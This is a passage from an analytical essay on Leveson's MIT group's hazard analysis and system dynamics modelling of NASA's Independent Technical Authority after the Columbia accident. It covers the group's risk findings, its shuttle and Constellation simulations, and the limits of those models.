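| Nobody takes a necessary action | The power stays on when the door opens | NASA has no general technical and safety standards |
| Someone takes a dangerous action | The power comes on while the door is open | The standards are inadequate |
| The action comes at the wrong time | The power goes off too long after the door opens | The standards stay the same while conditions change |
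| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a simple on or off command | Outside pressure gradually weakens the standards, and the process for approving changes is flawed |

Leveson lists the four risks in the last column without saying which kind of failure each came from, so the pairing is a reconstruction. The pairing shows why the method is useful for organisations. People asked what could go wrong with safety standards will probably think of bad standards, but they may not think of good standards that nobody updates as the vehicle ages.

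For the ITA as a whole, the group restated the four kinds of failure as general risks:

- The ITA makes or approves unsafe decisions.
- It rejects safe ones and loses support by being too cautious.
- It takes too long to decide.
- It makes good decisions that have too little effect on what NASA builds and flies.

The second of these suggests a risk missing from the standards example. The Chief Engineer might set standards so strict that projects can't meet them, which could lead to many waivers. The method prompts analysts to consider each possibility, but they still decide which ones make sense for a given duty.

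A system warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver, or approve so many that waivers became routine. If reviews took too long, engineers might start working around the warrant holder. Possible causes of an unsafe approval included poor information, lack of time and pressure from the programme, each of which needs a different remedy.

### What the analysis found

The group repeated this for every role and produced a list of about 250 risks. NASA's own risk experts had found about 100 by interviewing people involved and holding meetings. The two teams worked separately, and Leveson reports that her group's list included everything on NASA's.

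This comparison favours the structured method, but the totals exaggerate the difference. Many of the 250 risks were closely related because people with similar duties had similar risks. The MIT group had also included Congress and the White House in its control structure. Leveson acknowledges that NASA's team may have thought of some of the extra risks and discarded them.

The specific gaps are better evidence than the totals. An engineer with a safety concern was supposed to take it to a warrant holder, but the plan gave no way to complain about a warrant holder or about the ITA itself. Nobody was responsible for training engineers and managers to use hazard analyses in their decisions. Safety engineering was moving from the safety offices at NASA's field centres to the ITA, and the plan did not make clear who would keep the hazard logs or update the analyses as designs changed. It was also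 unclear which technical standards stayed with the headquarters safety office and which went to the ITA.

NASA could check all of these against its own documents and correct them without estimating probabilities or waiting for an accident.

The most important finding in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) is that warrant holders were protected from budget and schedule pressure, but the trusted agents who supplied their information were not. A trusted agent who reported a problem might delay the project he or she was also working on. A heavy workload could also make trusted agents less sensitive to safety problems. Many of the safety analyses came from NASA and contractor staff outside the ITA.

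NASA had therefore protected the decision-makers without fully protecting the information they used. Before Columbia, the shuttle programme had paid for the safety staff who were meant to check it. The new design removed that conflict of interest for warrant holders but left a similar one a level below them. Dulac and colleagues include this among the insights from their simulation, but the organisation chart alone shows it.

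It is less clear what NASA should have done about it. Trusted agents were useful because they worked on the projects and knew them well. The CAIB had complained that safety staff went into meetings where the other side "almost always has more information", and agents who worked only for the ITA might also have known less than the project staff. NASA could perhaps have given the ITA control of the agents' pay and promotion while leaving them on the projects. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recommend something close to this, that safety staff be independent of project management but not of engineering.

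To make the list of 250 risks manageable, the group used its judgement to sort them into three classes, based on when managers should look at them. Immediate concerns, such as whether people in the agency supported the new arrangement, belonged in NASA's planned assessment of the ITA. Longer-term concerns, such as whether good engineers would want to succeed the first warrant holders, could wait. NASA could handle the rest through ordinary inspections and similar processes. The list doesn't show how likely or how serious any of the risks was.

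The analysis also covered only the plan. It could show that nobody was assigned to train managers to use hazard analyses, but a written rule requiring that training wouldn't show whether it was any good. Written rules can also be broken, as when the shuttle programme violated the old review panel's rule about who could be its chair.

### The ITA in practice

Some of the predicted problems were already visible in the shuttle programme. Seven members of the task group that monitored NASA's return to flight (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) wrote in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that a senior programme manager said at a February 2005 review that items did not need certification to fly and that "we can even get waivers". Nobody at the table objected. At another meeting that month, the team responsible for the external tank announced that it would record gaps in the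 tank's certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which would avoid the need for waivers. This closely matches the MIT group's warning that engineers would find ways around the approval process.

Crippen and colleagues also report that NASA ignored a formal request from Ralph Roe of the Engineering and Safety Center to pause and evaluate a set of new computer models for assessing risks to the shuttle. The centre and others later carried out limited reviews. In 2004 Government Executive had quoted an official as saying that "we have the authority" to stop a flight, but formal authority evidently did not guarantee that concerns would be heard. Both meetings took place before the implementation plan of March 2005, so these incidents show the obstacles the ITA faced, not that it failed.

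In the summer of 2005, the MIT group warned that NASA was changing so quickly that the group's models already needed updating. NASA later moved the ITA from the Chief Engineer to the directors of its field centres, according to *Engineering a Safer World*. Under the plan the group had analysed, the directors were responsible for preserving the ITA's financial and managerial independence at their centres, but now they controlled the ITA itself. They were not programme managers, so the change didn't simply restore the old arrangement, but their centres depended on the programmes for much of their work. The 2005 analysis can't show whether the move weakened the ITA, because every duty and reporting line that changed would have to be traced again.

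The 2021 edition of NASA's rules for managing space flight programmes still separates technical authority from programme authority. It divides technical authority among engineering, safety, and health and medical staff.

The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. Two of the first 113 missions ended with the loss of the crew, and the shuttle then flew 22 more without another loss before it retired in 2011. If the risk on each flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three.

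## Simulating NASA's safety culture

The hazard analysis of the ITA examined a plan at one point in time, but safety at NASA had weakened over many years, through changes that made further changes more likely. To study this decline, Leveson's group used system dynamics, a method Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s to simulate how quantities change over time through feedback loops and delays.

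### How system dynamics works

Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA’s Safety Culture*, introduce the method with a piece of news spreading among 100 people. At the start one person knows the news and 99 don't. These two groups are the model's stocks, meaning quantities that build up or run down. People move from one stock to the other at a rate that depends on how often the informed meet the uninformed:

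people who learn the news each month = (people who know × people who don't) ÷ 100

At first the rate is 1 × 99 ÷ 100, or just under one person a month. It rises to nine a month when ten people know and peaks at 25 when half of them know. Then it falls, because fewer people are left to tell. For each small time step, the computer calculates the rate and moves the matching number of people from the group who don't know to the group who do. Half the people know after about four and a half months, and all but one after about nine.

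Two feedback loops produce this pattern. The first is a reinforcing loop, in which a change leads to more of the same. As more people learn the news, more people spread it. The second is a balancing loop, in which a change leads to something that counteracts it. Each person who hears the news leaves one fewer person to tell. Marais and Leveson point out in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that reinforcing loops often start slowly, so people may not notice the growth until it is too late to control.

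Delays make feedback harder to manage. In Marais and Leveson's example, a helmsman in a narrow channel turns the rudder, but his heavy ship takes time to respond. He thinks nothing has happened and turns the rudder further, and the ship swings towards the opposite bank.

### Success and complacency

After the Columbia accident, the group diagrammed the feedback loops that they thought had made the shuttle less safe. In the loop they called "Pushing the Limit", pressure to perform leads to more launches, successful launches raise expectations, and higher expectations add to the pressure.

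Success also makes people complacent, and complacency and budget cuts reduce the work they put into safety. Risk then rises, but there may be no accident for years, so the cuts seem harmless and managers have a reason to make more. After an accident, NASA fixes the problems that investigators found, and people can become complacent again because they believe the problems are fixed.

The group turned the diagram into a simple simulation, in which risk rose and fell in cycles. Dulac and colleagues concluded that managers should pay the most attention to safety when a programme seems to be doing very well. One possible remedy is for an outside body to enforce safety standards, so that budget and schedule pressure can't weaken them.

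Dulac, Owens and colleagues write in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models* that the diagram was useful for explaining the accident to NASA managers and astronauts. But its arrows don't show how strong each effect is. If complacency grew slowly enough, the same loops might describe a programme that stayed fairly safe. The group needed a more detailed model to compare possible reforms.

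### The shuttle model

Between September 2004 and February 2005 the group built a model of the shuttle programme from nine connected parts.

| Submodel | What it calculates | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | How often the shuttle flies | Managers' expectations, the backlog of flights, safety delays |
| Perceived success | How successful senior managers think the programme is | Successful launches, accidents |
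| Safety resources | How much of the budget goes to safety | Schedule pressure, past success |
| Safety status | The prestige and influence of safety staff | Managers' priorities, rewards, the rank of safety leaders |
| Safety knowledge and staffing | The number and experience of safety staff | Funding, hiring, retirement, contracting |
| Safety efforts | How well staff find and control hazards | Resources, skills, standards, lessons learned |
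| Incident learning | How many problems people report, investigate and fix | Fear of reporting, resources, schedule pressure |
| Ageing and maintenance | The effective age of the shuttle | Launch rate, maintenance, upgrades |
| Technical risk | How often anomalies and accidents occur | Age, inspections, safety work, the quality of repairs |

To simulate the pressures on NASA, the group drew on Leveson's long association with the agency, interviews with current and former employees, accident reports, books and press articles. They had also wanted to analyse the programme's management structure, but decided it was "too much of a mess to provide a useful model".

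In the basic simulation, concern for safety overtook concern for performance after each accident, but only until about the time the shuttle flew again. Risk fell slightly, then began climbing again as the shuttle aged and engineers fixed symptoms instead of causes. The group then changed some of the model's settings to compare three scenarios.

**Fixing symptoms or systemic factors.** In the simulation, risk rose quickly when NASA fixed only the immediate fault, such as the foam or the O-ring seals that failed on Challenger. Fixing only systemic factors worked best. It even did better than fixing some of each, because the simulated NASA had a fixed amount to spend. But the modellers had assumed that fixing symptoms has almost no effect on risk. This is hard to accept for Columbia, because NASA had to stop large pieces of foam from hitting the wing no matter how well it reformed its management.

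**Adding an ITA.** Risk was lower with an ITA, although it still rose over time. This result also follows largely from the group's assumptions that an ITA would bring in respected leaders, give them more power, let people report problems without fear, and favour repairs that dealt with underlying causes. In the model, one setting for the independence of safety oversight directly changes how many problems people report and investigate, and how many repairs a review panel rejects.

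The simulation therefore shows only what might happen if the ITA worked as intended. There is some outside evidence for the assumption about fear. Marais and Leveson cite the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to give pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions. Reports tripled, then fell to about a sixth after it withdrew the immunity. But this doesn't show that an ITA would make NASA's engineers feel equally safe.

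In the simulation, giving more work to contractors made little difference to risk until NASA no longer had the capacity to oversee them. After that, risk rose steeply. Leveson and colleagues call this a tipping point, where reinforcing loops overwhelm the balancing loops that had kept the system stable. The idea is plausible for a programme that had already handed much of its safety work to United Space Alliance. But they label the levels of contracting only from "low" to "very high", so NASA couldn't use the result to tell how close it was to the tipping point.

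### How the ITA might succeed or collapse

For the 2005 ITA study, the group replaced the submodel for safety status with one for the ITA. The new submodel included the workload, training and influence of the ITA's staff, and how attractive the jobs were to good engineers.

The group ran this model 200 times, each time randomly changing the inputs that described the ITA by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than 75 per cent of the runs the ITA had lasting success, and in the rest it collapsed.

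In the successful runs, the ITA quickly became as effective and credible as the model allowed, and risk stayed very low for a long time. People then began to see safety as a solved problem. Money went to more urgent work, the quality of safety analyses declined, and the ITA's effectiveness fell somewhat before levelling off.

A serious accident or incident interrupted the successful runs at around month 850. Dulac and colleagues linked it to ageing equipment. But Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) write in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* that the modellers themselves inserted an accident or incident near the end of the simulations. If so, its timing is not evidence about ageing.

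In the other runs, the ITA also began well but soon declined, because it lacked some combination of resources, staff and support. As it lost influence, it became less able to reduce risk, and accidents became frequent. NASA then spent more on safety, but by then the ITA had too little credibility for the money to help much. Its overwhelmed staff granted many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

Part of the problem was a bottleneck in investigations. The ITA relied on trusted agents, who also had project work. When incidents increased, the agents could at first investigate faster, which kept the backlog under control. With still more incidents, they began to investigate less thoroughly, which led to weaker repairs. Eventually they couldn't keep up. A balancing loop had become a reinforcing one, in which the backlog got harder to clear as it grew.

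This result is one of the more useful ones because it doesn't depend much on exact numbers. NASA could check how much time trusted agents had for investigations and what would happen if the number of incidents doubled. Dulac and colleagues suggested spreading technical decisions among more people.

### Looking for early warnings

The group also wanted to find leading indicators, measures that change long enough before risk rises for managers to act. In the simulation, waivers were a lagging indicator because they accumulated noticeably only when risk was already rising fast. The CAIB's count of the shuttle's waivers can't confirm this, because a total doesn't show whether the waivers came before or after risk rose.

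The number of incidents under investigation looked more promising, and Dulac and colleagues recommend it as a leading indicator in their 2007 report. But they also write that it rises "at the same time as technical risk", which by the usual definition makes it a coincident indicator. It could still be useful, since managers can count investigations but can't observe risk directly.

The count would be hard to interpret, though. It could rise because the shuttle was becoming more dangerous or because people felt freer to report problems, as the ITA intended. It could also stay low because warrant holders weren't hearing about problems. The group recognised this last difficulty and suggested comparing the count with NASA's separate problem-reporting database. That would help only if the database was reasonably complete, and before Columbia many foam strikes were missing from it.

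Their other main candidate for a leading indicator was the quality of the people the ITA could recruit. Engineers know which jobs carry prestige, so a drop in the number of good applicants might show that the ITA was losing influence before risk rose much. This seems a better candidate, but it also comes from the simulation, and Dulac and colleagues said in 2005 that the indicators still needed testing on the real organisation.

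### Designing the shuttle's successor

In 2006 NASA's exploration directorate asked the group to model Constellation, the programme to develop a new spacecraft and rockets after the shuttle. This time they interviewed 44 NASA employees over three months and used public data on budgets and staffing. In 38 of the 41 interviews, employees reviewed part of the model, and their comments led to changes in its structure and equations.

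The model treats managers as a kind of controller. When work falls behind, they apply pressure in proportion to the delay:

schedule pressure = K × (planned progress − actual progress)

K stands for how strongly managers react, and the group varied it from 0 to 10. They did the same for the pressure to finish safety analyses on time.

Strong schedule pressure changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent but made the finished system much less safe. People worked faster at first, but they became exhausted and made mistakes they later had to correct. Safety analyses lost priority and arrived too late to influence the design. Giving safety a high priority improved safety and lowered costs, because engineers had less work to redo.

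In the same simulations, costs also fell when schedule pressure was high and safety had a low priority. The programme then finished sooner, but the system was less safe. A manager who looked only at cost would have no strong reason to prefer the safer way of saving money.

The staffing scenario covered 2004 to 2016. If Constellation took over the shuttle's budget and workforce without hiring more civil servants, it would inherit the shuttle's heavy reliance on contractors. In the model, this made the new system less safe, partly because contractors became harder to oversee. But the result depended on the assumption that a civil servant costs less than a contractor, which some people at NASA disputed.

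Changing the requirements during development delayed the system and made it less safe. Replacing up to 2 per cent of the requirements every year did almost as much harm as replacing up to 20 per cent every five years. At those limits, the small changes would add up to about half as much as the large ones over five years, which makes the result a little less surprising.

In another scenario, giving safety staff more power greatly improved safety and took only slightly more money and time. This is encouraging for the idea behind the ITA. However, the group again raised that power directly, without simulating how NASA would grant it or whether managers would resist.

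### Can the results be trusted?

The ITA succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, but this figure depends on the starting values and the 30 per cent range, both of which the modellers chose. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the real ITA would succeed. The more informative result is that fairly modest differences in resources and support led to such different outcomes, although this too depends on how strong the modellers made the loops.

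The risk scores aren't probabilities either. In the Constellation model, the safety of the finished system is an index based on how many hazard analyses engineers used, how good those analyses were and how much of the design met its safety requirements. A score twice as high doesn't mean half as many accidents. Good safety analysis also raises the index by definition, so the model can't show how much such analysis reduces accidents.

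The time scale is another problem. The graphs for the shuttle and ITA models run for 1,000 months, or about 83 years. NASA flew the shuttle for 30 years, and when the group ran the ITA model, NASA already planned to retire the fleet around 2010. The model's results for an ITA after several decades had little bearing on the shuttle's few remaining years.

Experts on NASA and safety culture reviewed each part of the shuttle model, and the group checked that the results seemed reasonable. The group also tested parts of the ITA model separately, checking, for example, whether the safety budget stayed constant when nothing put pressure on it. Someone who had not helped build the Constellation model tried extreme values in it, which exposed some errors in its logic. These tests also showed that some points on which experts disagreed made little difference to the results.

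Such checks can show that a model behaves as its builders and reviewers expect, but not that NASA behaves the same way. The shuttle model reproduces the brief attention to safety that followed Challenger, but the group had built it partly from reports on that accident and on Columbia. A stronger test would have set up the model using information from before 1986 and compared its results for later years with actual launches, safety staffing and reported anomalies. Constellation can't provide such a test, because the US government cancelled it in 2010, before it had carried any astronauts.

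In reply to such worries, Dulac and colleagues quote the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, some are useful." They advise readers to learn how an organisation might respond to a decision rather than concentrate on the numbers. For example, a policy might help at first and do harm later, or a bottleneck might stop it from working. Leveson and colleagues had likewise said they were not calculating the likelihood of accidents.

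This defence works well for the investigation bottleneck and the warning about complacency after success. It works less well for the claim that schedule pressure barely affects completion time, or for choosing one warning sign over another, because these depend on the size and timing of the effects. The 2007 report also claims more than its defence supports. The researchers "feel that this hypothesis has been validated", meaning the hypothesis that people can model, analyse and engineer safety culture with the same logic as a physical system. They had shown that they could build such a model and that NASA staff found much of it credible, but not that changing a real safety culture would produce the results they simulated.

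NASA requested both the ITA study and the Constellation study, but according to the 2007 report, people unfamiliar with system dynamics couldn't use the models without a specially designed interface. Stephen Friedenthal, a graduate student in the group, had built a prototype interface for the ITA model, with menus, graphs and a display of the warning signs. To use the model for early warnings, managers would also have needed someone to update it as NASA reorganised.
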